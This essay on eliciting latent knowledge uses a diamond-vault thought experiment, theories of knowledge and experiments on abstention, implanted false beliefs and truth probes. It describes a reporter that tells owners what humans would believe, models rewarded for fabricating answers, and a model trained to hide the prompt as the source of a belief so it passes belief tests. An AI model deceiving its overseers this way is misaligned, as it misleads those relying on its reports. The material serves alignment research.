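People may not use probabilities well. Liu and Cohan cite research in which verbal expressions of confidence did more than numbers to help people judge a model's credibility and to improve the accuracy of people working with AI. But words lose information that the owner may need. The scale Eikema and colleagues used translates any confidence up to 0.1 as "impossible", and one of their trained models used that word in about a third of its answers. A theft with a probability of 0.08 is possible, and close to the point where the owner should pay for an inspection. The owner can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance to inspect whenever the number is above 0.1, so that nobody has to judge how worrying the number sounds.

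A reporter can also give a moderate probability when the predictor has a clear belief. Suppose thefts occur in 20 percent of videos and the predictor detects every one, but the reporter always answers "20 percent". The reporter is perfectly calibrated, yet it hides which videos the predictor has identified as showing thefts. The owner inspects every night at a cost of 10 per night, when an informative reporter would have reduced the average to 2. The problem is hard to detect on any single night because "20 percent" is never clearly wrong. The Brier score does expose it over many nights, but only if someone knows which nights had thefts. The reporter's average penalty would be 0.16, compared with zero for a reporter that passed on the predictor's view.

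The most serious objection for ELK is that a scoring rule, like the 0–1 reward for best guesses, makes honest reporting the best strategy only where someone applies it. If people's judgments stand in for the outcomes, even a proper score rewards the model for reporting how likely people are to say there was a theft. In easy training cases, a human simulator that states probabilities would score as well as the direct translator. In the memory-reading example, the direct translator would report "30 percent" and the human simulator "97 percent", but the Brier score could distinguish them only if someone checked the pedestal on many such occasions.

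## Reporting only what the model knows

If a reporter gives a probability, the owner has to decide how far to rely on it. A stricter reporter would make that decision itself, stating plainly what the predictor knows and answering "I don't know" to everything else. ARC has summarised ELK in similar terms, as being about questions whose right answer the model knows. In a talk on ELK, Christiano argued that eliciting knowledge would do much to make powerful AI safe to deploy, even if it worked only when the model's knowledge was fairly obvious and easy to put into human terms.

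### Why a flat statement should express knowledge

An owner who hears "The diamond is there" will usually send the guard home without asking how likely it is. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. If that is right, a reporter that makes unqualified statements without knowledge can lead the owner to act when they shouldn't, even if the statements are true.

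The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) for a matching rule that speakers should assert only what they know. He cites evidence from ordinary conversation, where we can challenge almost any assertion by asking "How do you know?", and a speaker with no answer is expected to back down. It also sounds wrong to say "The diamond is there, but I don't know that it is", although both halves could be true.

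Williamson also argues from lotteries. Suppose you tell a friend that their ticket didn't win, before either of you has heard the result, and your only grounds are that the odds against it were a million to one. Your friend could fairly resent this on finding out how little you had to go on, even if the ticket did lose. A rule that allowed us to assert whatever is true, or whatever is very probable, would permit the remark. Williamson's rule forbids it, provided that odds alone don't give us knowledge.

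Not everyone accepts the rule. Matthew Weiner objects that people can properly make predictions they don't know to be true, as when an experienced captain says that the enemy will attack at nightfall. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it to her class because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she says, so she can't know it, yet she seems to be doing her job well. But a reporter like her wouldn't give an owner the predictor's own view, even if the evidence supported what it said.

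Knowledge appeals to the vault's owner because it lets them stop checking. Brian Weatherson, in the chapter *Belief* of a 2024 book on knowledge, holds that someone knows something only if they properly take it to be settled. The owner wants to know which questions are settled and which they still need to check.

### True, justified and lucky

To report only what a model knows, a reporter needs a test for knowledge. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* gave two counterexamples to the traditional test, justified true belief.

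In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion was true, he believed it, and he had good reasons for it, but his own coins made it true, not the ones he had counted in Jones's pocket.

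Most people deny that Smith knew, but he did know on Crispin Sartwell's view that any true belief counts as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, starts with this one. Under it, a reporter restricted to knowledge would only have to avoid passing on false beliefs.

The SmartVault can produce a Gettier case too. Suppose that on each of 10,000 nights the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal. On 9,990 of them the picture is live and the diamond is there. On the other ten, a thief has made the camera play an old recording. Nine of these thieves take the diamond. The tenth can't open the glass case, so the diamond stays on its pedestal while the recording plays.

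The predictor can't tell recordings from live pictures, so every night it gives a probability of 0.999 that the diamond is there. This is well calibrated, because the diamond is there on 9,991 nights out of 10,000. On the night of the tenth thief, the reporter answers "The diamond is there". The predictor believes this for excellent reasons, and it's true, but the belief relies on a recording that would look the same whatever had happened in the vault that evening.

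### Repairing the definition

Michael Clark responded to Gettier's paper in the year it appeared by adding the requirement that the belief not rest on any falsehood. Smith's conclusion fails this requirement because it rests on the falsehood that Jones will get the job, and the predictor's fails if it rests on the falsehood that the picture is live. But the requirement is hard to apply to a neural network, because the predictor may treat every picture as live without representing that assumption anywhere.

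Alvin Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) describes a true belief that involves no false step. Henry drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only fronts but look perfect from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one and thinks "That's a barn". Goldman argues that Henry doesn't know this, because he can't tell the real barn from the fakes around it. The predictor is in the same position because it can't distinguish live pictures from recordings.

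Goldman also developed the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. How reliable the predictor's process was on the tenth thief's night depends on how we describe it. "Believing what the camera shows" is right on 9,991 nights out of 10,000. "Believing what a recording shows" is right on one night out of ten. Both descriptions are accurate, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to choose between them, a difficulty they call the generality problem.

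Robert Nozick proposed a different condition for knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). The condition, now called sensitivity, is that the person would not believe the claim by the same method if it were false. On the tenth thief's night, the recording would still have shown a diamond if the real one had been gone. The predictor would still have believed the diamond was there, so it didn't know. On an ordinary night, if the owner had taken the diamond out, the live picture would have shown an empty pedestal. The predictor would no longer have believed the diamond was there, so it did know.

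This seems to give the right verdicts, but it has an awkward consequence. The predictor never knows that no recording is hiding a theft, because it would believe this even if one were. Yet on an ordinary night it does know that the diamond is there, which implies that no recording is hiding a theft. Nozick accepted that we can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. A reporter built on his condition would tell the owner that the diamond is there and then answer "I don't know" when asked whether a recording is hiding a theft.

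Ernest Sosa suggested reversing the condition, so that a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. Duncan Pritchard's *Epistemic Luck* (2005) puts this in terms of possible worlds. A safe belief is true in nearly all the situations that could easily have arisen and in which the person forms it in the same way. To test for sensitivity, we imagine that the diamond is missing, however far-fetched that is, and consider whether the person would still hold the belief. Safety depends instead on whether the diamond could easily have been missing while the person held the belief. On the tenth thief's night it could have been, because a slightly better tool would have opened the case.

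One of the two conditions can hold without the other. If the glass case is unbreakable, so that no thief could ever have taken the diamond, the predictor's belief is safe, although it still rests on a recording. Pritchard discusses a similar case, in which a man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer whose needle wanders at random, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the heating to match the reading. The man is always right, and could not easily have been wrong, but few people would say he knows the temperature. Pritchard therefore added the requirement that the belief be true partly because of the person's own abilities.

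The table shows whether each account of knowledge implies that the predictor knows the diamond is there when a recording is playing and the thief has failed.

| Account | Case that thieves usually open | Unbreakable case |
|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | Knows | Knows |
| Reliability of believing the camera | Knows | Knows |
| Reliability of believing a recording | Does not know | Knows |
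| Sensitivity | Does not know | Does not know |
| Safety | Does not know | Knows |

Linda Zagzebski argued in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) that repairs of this kind will keep failing as long as a belief can meet the extra condition and still be false. She takes a belief that meets the condition but is false through bad luck, then adds some good luck that makes it true. In the vault, a recording could hide a successful theft, and a second thief could then drop an identical diamond on the pedestal. The people building the reporter therefore have no settled definition of knowledge to build into it.

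ELK researchers have also run into these questions. Abram Demski's post *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) lists "truth tracking" among its proposals, a term philosophers often use for Nozick's account. Joseph Emerson's Alignment Forum post *Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain* begins by clarifying the concepts of belief and knowledge. One of the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list resembles sensitivity. They look for a part of the computation that improves the forecast only because the diamond really is gone.

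### What the owner loses by hearing a lucky truth

The owner loses nothing on the night of the tenth thief. They hear that the diamond is there, and it is. Socrates makes this point in Plato's *Meno* when he says that a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there as well as knowledge would.

The harm from a lucky true answer comes later, because the process that produced it also reported that the diamond was there on the nine nights when thieves took it. An owner who opens the vault after the lucky night and finds the diamond has, if anything, more reason to trust the reporter. If training rewards true answers, it will fully reward this one and reinforce the process that failed on the other nine nights.

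Beliefs that are true by luck are also easily lost when the believer learns more. Williamson gives the example of a burglar who ransacks a house all night because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had believed this only because of a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer, he would have looked under the bed and given up. Similarly, if the predictor learns that the picture is a recording, its credence that the diamond is there should drop from 0.999 to 0.1, since only one thief in ten fails. A predictor that had detected the thief's failure directly could learn about the recording and still be sure that the diamond is there.

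### Nights that look the same from inside

A reporter that works only from the predictor's state can't filter out the lucky truths. The predictor receives the same picture on the ninth thief's night as on the tenth's, and we can suppose that everything else it observes is the same too. Its internal state is then identical on both nights, so any rule that uses only that state must allow an answer on both or on neither. If the rule allows an answer, the owner hears a falsehood on the ninth thief's night. Preventing that falsehood would mean keeping the reporter silent every night, including the 9,990 ordinary ones, because those look the same to the predictor as well.

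Some philosophers would reject the claim that the predictor's state is the same whether or not it knows. On the common view, knowing combines a mental state, belief, with facts outside the mind. Williamson holds that knowing is itself a mental state, one that a person can be in only if the claim is true. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* defends part of this position, arguing that being in a certain mental state can be enough for knowing. If so, someone who knows and someone who is right by luck differ mentally. But that difference wouldn't help the vault's owner, because the reporter reads the numbers in a network, and those are the same on both nights however we define a mental state.

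In practice, a filter meant to report only knowledge selects answers by the predictor's confidence, perhaps adjusted for its past reliability. Confidence can be a very poor guide to knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers aren't always random guesses, since models also repeat common human misconceptions and may do so confidently. A filter set at 95 percent would let through all nine false answers about the recordings, because the predictor's confidence was 99.9 percent.

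### Knowable and guessable

Friedl and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty. They note that no philosophical theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and they define a simpler concept, being in a position to know, which depends only on what the agent can observe and how the world really works.

Let O stand for everything the agent observes before it answers a question about Y. They call Y knowable if, for every observation o that can occur, there is a single value y(o) such that

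Pr(Y = y(o) | O = o) = 1

The probability here belongs to the objective model of the environment, not to the agent. The observation has to settle the question completely.

This looks stronger than necessary, since an honest best guess can be right without being certain. They therefore define a second notion, which makes precise what it means to be in a position to guess correctly. Y is guessable if every observation that can occur singles out one value y(o) as more likely than any other, and if

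Pr(O = o and Y ≠ y(o)) = 0

The second condition means that the agent never, except with probability zero, both sees o and finds that the most likely value is wrong.

They then prove that the two notions are equivalent, and the proof is short. Suppose Y is guessable. The chance of an error given o is the chance of o and an error together, divided by the chance of o:

Pr(Y ≠ y(o) | O = o) = Pr(O = o and Y ≠ y(o)) / Pr(O = o) = 0

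The division is allowed because o can occur. So y(o) has probability 1, and Y is knowable. Conversely, suppose Y is knowable. Then y(o) has probability 1, so it is the most likely value. The chance of seeing o and being wrong can't be larger than the chance of being wrong given o, which is zero. So Y is guessable.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition of "guessable" already rules out any chance of error, so the requirement that one value be the most likely adds nothing. The referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time can't guess correctly in this sense, although anyone would call his guesses good. The predictor in the vault can't either, although its answer is right on 99.91 percent of nights. A reporter that could answer only knowable questions would never answer the one about the vault.

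If we loosen the definition to allow a small overall chance of error, the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose the recordings are slightly blurred, and the live picture is equally blurred on ten other nights. All nine thefts then fall among 20 blurred nights. "The diamond is there" is still the best guess on each of them, and it is still wrong on only 0.09 percent of all nights. But it is wrong on 45 percent of the blurred nights, so a low average error rate can hide a much higher one in the situations that matter.

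Even perfect observations don't guarantee knowledge, as the case of the suspicious referee shows. To find out whether an agent knows something, we also have to look at its beliefs.

### What silence hides

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.4 that someone has tampered with the camera and stolen the diamond. It doesn't know whether this happened, so a reporter restricted to knowledge answers "I don't know". But the owner most needs to hear from the reporter in this case. With the earlier costs of 100 for a theft and 10 for an inspection, the expected loss without an inspection is 40, which is more than the inspection costs.

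The owner could inspect whenever the reporter is silent. But with a threshold of 95 percent, the reporter is silent when the probability of theft is 0.06 as well as when it is much higher, and the owner can't tell these cases apart. At 0.06, an inspection costs more than the expected loss of 6.

A filter can favour the wrong reporter. In the memory-reading example, the predictor's credence that the diamond was there was 0.3, and a human's would have been 0.97. With a threshold of 95 percent, the direct translator would answer "I don't know" and the human simulator would answer "yes". An owner who treats a definite answer as a sign of knowledge would prefer the human simulator.

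A defender of Williamson's rule can reply that the reporter should state what it does know, which may be something about probabilities. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that credences, as well as outright beliefs, can amount to knowledge. If she is right, the reporter could properly assert that there is a 40 percent chance of theft. This answers the objection, but it gives up most of what made the position distinctive, because the owner again receives a credence. The rule would forbid only credences that the predictor has no good grounds for, and the reporter would need a way to recognise them.

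### Training a model to abstain

Nobody has a usable test for whether a reporter is speaking only from knowledge, so training can't reward that directly. Training can, however, reward the reporter for abstaining when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training and testing reward guessing instead.

They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least about 20 percent of its answers about birthdays at this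 stage.

The other part is grading. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true even of a random date, which has one chance in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they looked at grade this way.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the remaining answers. One abstains when unsure and scores 60, while the other always guesses, gets ten more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A developer who chooses by score will choose the model that makes things up.

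Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 1, the model that abstains still scores 60, and the model that guesses drops to 40.

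The expected score also rises with p, so a model that answers should give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The rule therefore elicits the model's best guess only when the model is confident enough in it. When the predictor's probabilities were 0.45 for the vault, 0.35 for a robber's pack and 0.20 for abroad, the answer would have been "in the vault" with a threshold of 0.4 and "I don't know" with a threshold of 0.5.

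If the question states a confidence threshold, the owner can learn something about the predictor's credence even when the reporter abstains. Suppose the owner asks whether a theft has taken place, and the predictor gives "no" a probability of 60 percent. The reporter should answer "no" at a threshold of 50 percent and abstain at 75 percent, so the owner can infer that the probability of a theft is between 25 and 50 percent. With enough thresholds, the owner could work out the credence as precisely as they liked. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it gives the most useful answer it can at each threshold and abstains when it isn't confident enough. People can check this by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at different thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

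The penalty also has to leave some reward for answering. Kalai and colleagues observe that a system that never makes things up is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system would obey Williamson's rule but be of little use to the owner of a vault.

### How well models abstain

Models use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but their thresholds are often low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B could abstain and was not told how sure it should be before answering. It became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6 percent. By the formula above, that threshold is right if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points.

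The model's answers also responded to an instructed confidence threshold, though imperfectly. In a statistical model fitted to its behaviour, its confidence had only about two thirds of the weight of the threshold. If the instructions raised the threshold by 10 percentage points, the AI model needed about 15 points more confidence to be equally willing to answer. An owner who asks for 90 percent confidence can't assume that the reporter will apply exactly that standard.

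*CalibraRL* (2026) proposes training for models that answer questions from a set of documents. The training encourages correct answers and appropriate abstention, and discourages errors and needless abstention. It estimates the model's confidence by averaging the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text in its answer. This takes little compute because it needs only one answer. But if the first two words of a three-word answer have a probability of 0.98 each, and the last word, which carries the content, has a probability of 0.45, the average is about 0.80, well above the model's confidence in the answer as a whole.

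*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a test may mark a valid answer as wrong because its wording is not on the accepted list. With a penalty of 9 points per error, a few such scoring mistakes could teach a model to withhold answers it knows.

A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its reasons are good. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, faulty reasoning for mathematics questions that happened to end in the correct answer. GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 99 percent after reading it, almost the same as after reading correct reasoning. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 99 percent with the correct reasoning to 83 percent with the faulty version.

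Two other measures of confidence, one based on word probabilities and the other on repeated answers, tended to rise with lucky evidence much as they did with good evidence. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models didn't properly account for how unreliable the evidence was. A confidence filter would therefore have let many of these answers through, although their grounds were close to those in Gettier's cases.

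Older models also had trouble with the word "know". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, and found that they had no firm grasp of the principle that people can know only what is true. The models were also better at checking statements that began with "I know" (92.1 percent correct) than those that didn't (85.7 percent), which suggests that they treated the phrase as evidence that the statement was true. Newer models may do better, but understanding the word wouldn't enable a model to tell a recording from a live picture.

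### Reporting reliability beside the belief

The reporter could make better use of what the philosophers found by passing on every belief, with a note on how well the process behind it has performed. The predictor can't check whether its own belief is true or lucky, but other people can test how it forms such beliefs. The owner would then hear about the 40 percent suspicion and also learn which confident answers to be wary of.

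A post on the forum LessWrong, *what are we actually evaluating when we say a belief tracks*, offers a theoretical basis for this by proposing that we treat knowledge as justified belief, without requiring it to be true. It argues that when we praise someone's beliefs for tracking the truth, we are really praising their procedures for forming beliefs. This definition allows people to know falsehoods, which departs from how nearly everyone uses the word "know", but it is sensible as advice about what to test.

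Nozick's condition suggests one such test. A team could play recordings on 200 nights, leaving the diamond in place on half of them and removing it on the rest. If the reporter answers "The diamond is there" every time, it will be right on 100 nights, but its answers will not have varied with whether the diamond was there. The owner would then know to discount this answer whenever a recording might be playing. If the reporter is right on all 200 nights, the owner can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on recordings of that kind is below 1.5 percent.

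The owner faces the generality problem again in practice, because they have to decide which tests tonight's case resembles. Both the 99.91 percent record on all nights and the 10 percent record on nights with recordings are relevant, and the owner can't choose between them without some idea of whether a recording is playing. They could combine the two if they knew how common recordings were.

The team can also stage only the tricks it has thought of. ELK is meant to help with tampering that no human would recognise, and the team may have no track record to report for such cases. The owner would then have to rely on the predictor's own credence, with a warning that nobody has tested it there.

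## Models whose picture of the world is mistaken

The vault's owner can learn from staged tests how often the predictor is wrong, but not always why. The reason matters because a predictor that never received the evidence needs a different fix from one that received it but misinterpreted it.

### Three kinds of mistake

Suppose a scale under the pedestal also sends its readings to the predictor. In each of these cases, the predictor gives a probability of 0.97 that the diamond is there:

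- The predictor lacks information. A thief has left a glass copy that looks and weighs exactly the same as the diamond.
- The predictor has the information but a wrong model of the world. The copy is two grams too light, and the scale shows it. The predictor has wrongly learned that cold weather lowers the reading by two grams, and tonight is cold.
- The predictor has a wrong model that gives right predictions. Nobody has touched the diamond, and cold weather really does make this scale read two grams low. But the predictor represents the diamond itself as losing weight in the cold. It forecasts every reading correctly.

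The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond there?"

| What the reporter gives | Lacks information | Misreads information | Wrong model, right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
| The predictor's best guess | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The predictor's credence | "97%" | "97%" | "97%" |
| Only what the predictor knows | No answer | No answer | "Yes", on most accounts |
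| Only what it holds at 95% certainty or more | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The owner can't tell from a report of belief which of the three cases this is. Asking why the reading fell helps a little. In the case of the light copy, an honest reporter will say that the weather caused it. In the last case, it will say that the diamond became lighter, and the owner may notice that diamonds don't lose weight like that.

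When the predictor misreads the scale, it still has the information to answer correctly, like the suspicious referee, so a reporter trained on the truth could learn to correct the misreading and answer "no". But no reporter can do better, except by luck, when the thief has left a perfect copy.

### Implanting a false belief

It isn't obvious which of these answers a method for reading a real network's internal state would give. To find out, researchers need a model that is wrong about something they have chosen in advance. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make such models by implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta.

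Some of the false facts contradict basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others are technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest are invented news from shortly before or after the model's training data ends. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences.

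The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. The simplest was to put it in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the weights that link one concept to another, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on invented articles, textbook pages and reports written as if the fact were true. They used 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing the subject up.

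It is easy to get a model to repeat that cakes bake at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues measured three things to find out whether the model also believed it.

Generality is whether the model uses the false fact when nobody has mentioned it. The model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually answered as if the false fact were true, except for some of the absurd facts, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

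Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that asserted the false claim, and debate for four turns with a second model that argued against the claim. Prompted models often gave the claim up, but models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was absurd. The model that believed in inverse cube gravity used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

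More reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, was told to look for contradictions and reasoned about six implanted facts for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one case it recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The third measure uses probes on the model's internal representations. The researchers trained the probes on 200 ordinary questions with true and false answers, then applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. This happened for most facts, both with prompting and with training on documents, but again not for the most absurd ones.

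The probability that the original model gave to the false answer, a measure of how plausible it found the fact beforehand, explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most measures. The number of documents also mattered, and the false belief usually appeared at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could recognise such documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted all but the absurd facts. The belief did not form when the model was instead trained on conversations in which it was told to pretend the fact was true. The researchers suggest that the model then learned to play a role without changing its own view.

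### Truth, belief or plausibility

Suppose a probe has learned from ordinary facts to separate true statements from false ones, and someone then trains the model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The probe now classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true. If it followed the facts themselves, it would still classify "cakes bake at 350°F" as true, so it follows something about the model, which is what supporters of reporting belief hope for. In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues reason in the other direction, taking a high probe error rate as a sign that the model genuinely believes the implanted fact.

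It would be circular to use the model's belief in the falsehood to show that the probe tracks belief, and then use the probe to show that the model believes the falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that checking whether an implanted belief took hold is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes. For models trained on documents, the behavioural tests provide evidence of belief that doesn't depend on the probe, since these models used the false fact in unrelated tasks and defended it under pressure.

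They don't provide one for the prompted models. The standard probes also gave wrong results for those models, yet the models dropped the fact when challenged. So a probe may track what a model is treating as true in the present conversation, which may differ from what it would say on reflection. A vault owner who relied on such a probe could get a false answer because someone had slipped a sentence into the model's instructions.

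Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and left 20 other subjects alone. They then trained probes to detect what was actually true on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed for all the invented events dated after the end of the training data and for three of the five dated just before it.

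This could mean that the model still keeps a record of the truth about the less plausible facts, which would be good news for anyone who wants truth reported. But a probe can recognise an implanted fact by other signs. One of these probes turned out to rely partly on whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and whether it seemed normal or surprising. The synthetic documents contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, so a probe that had learned this difference could pick out the implanted falsehoods even if the model believed them.

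Later work supports the link with belief using different evidence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated the activity in a model's middle layers into words while it answered, and counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared when the original model dealt with a false claim. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, they appeared less often for that fact but still appeared for other falsehoods, so the training had not simply damaged the model's ability to recognise falsehoods.

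Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to believe whatever fact someone places in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, they tested it on facts it had never seen. In 86 percent of its responses to simple questions, the model acted as if the new fact were true and didn't mention the prompt, compared with 9 percent for the original model. They then rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source. They warn that this makes the behavioural measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to pass a test of belief without believing the fact.

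Role-play is a useful contrast because the model says false things that it presumably doesn't believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and tested them on falsehoods that people of the time accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

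| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defends the falsehood when challenged | Reasons from it in other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad change for the worse that can follow training on narrowly harmful material. In that row, the rise in probe score is for falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider set of statements. Models that had only learned to answer in character said what Darwin would have said, but their probe scores hardly moved, as they should if the probes measure belief. After the deeper character training, models acted about as committed to their claims as models with emergent misalignment did, but their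 probe scores rose less than half as much. Either these models defended claims they didn't fully believe, or the probes missed part of what they believed.

The probes also seem to respond to common opinion. The historical falsehoods scored 0.43 on average after the lighter training, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. The original model may give some credence to the aether, but it is at least as likely that a probe scores claims as partly true because many people once asserted them. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

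The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a similar warning sign. Before the models had any training on the subject, a probe assigned the invented claim that astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024 a probability of 0.85 in one model and 0.94 in a smaller one. The claim was plausible, but the models had no evidence for it.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people train probes. As *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the labels are based on the facts, because nobody knows how the model itself would label a statement. We can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but not whether the model agrees. A probe with only two outputs must also classify a statement as true or false when the model has no view, and its score is not necessarily a degree of belief. Some models may not have much for a probe to find. *Probing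 the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not every model represents truth consistently, and that whether a model does depends on how capable it is.

Many tests also exclude the questions that could show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, and tests whether probes can recover this belief while the model plays someone who denies it. But the researchers discard every question that the assistant gets wrong. The default belief is therefore true for every remaining question, so a probe that tracks truth will score the same as one that tracks belief.

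### Good predictions from a bad map

A wrong model of the world that makes good predictions is harder to notice than an implanted falsehood, which shows up as soon as someone checks it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and co-authors looked for such a model by training networks built like language models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each network saw a ride's start, destination and turns so far, and learned to predict the next turn. The most accurate one, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99 percent of the time.

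The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the networks' routes implied, and it looked little like Manhattan. The networks also performed much worse when the researchers forced the taxi off its preferred route three quarters of the time. They concluded that the networks planned routes well without having learned the street map.

That conclusion no longer holds for the best network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the network's internal activity and found an accurate map. The researchers could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections, and could usually recover which intersection each street led to. The network's illegal turns came mainly from errors in tracking the taxi's position. On long and unusual routes, its signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals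 for other intersections interfered. When the researchers repeatedly strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of difficult rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

Networks trained on shortest routes do fit the original description. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position that accurately for only 13 to 17 percent of intersections, and these networks almost never recovered from forced detours. They had learned the rough direction of the destination but had a poor map of the streets. An earlier follow-up, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), had already changed the test so that failing to plan a long route would not count as evidence of a bad map.

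In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Newton's law explains these orbits by a force between the sun and each planet:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces, giving it the correct values for 1 percent of the observations in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. Five samples produced five different nonsensical formulas.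 In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

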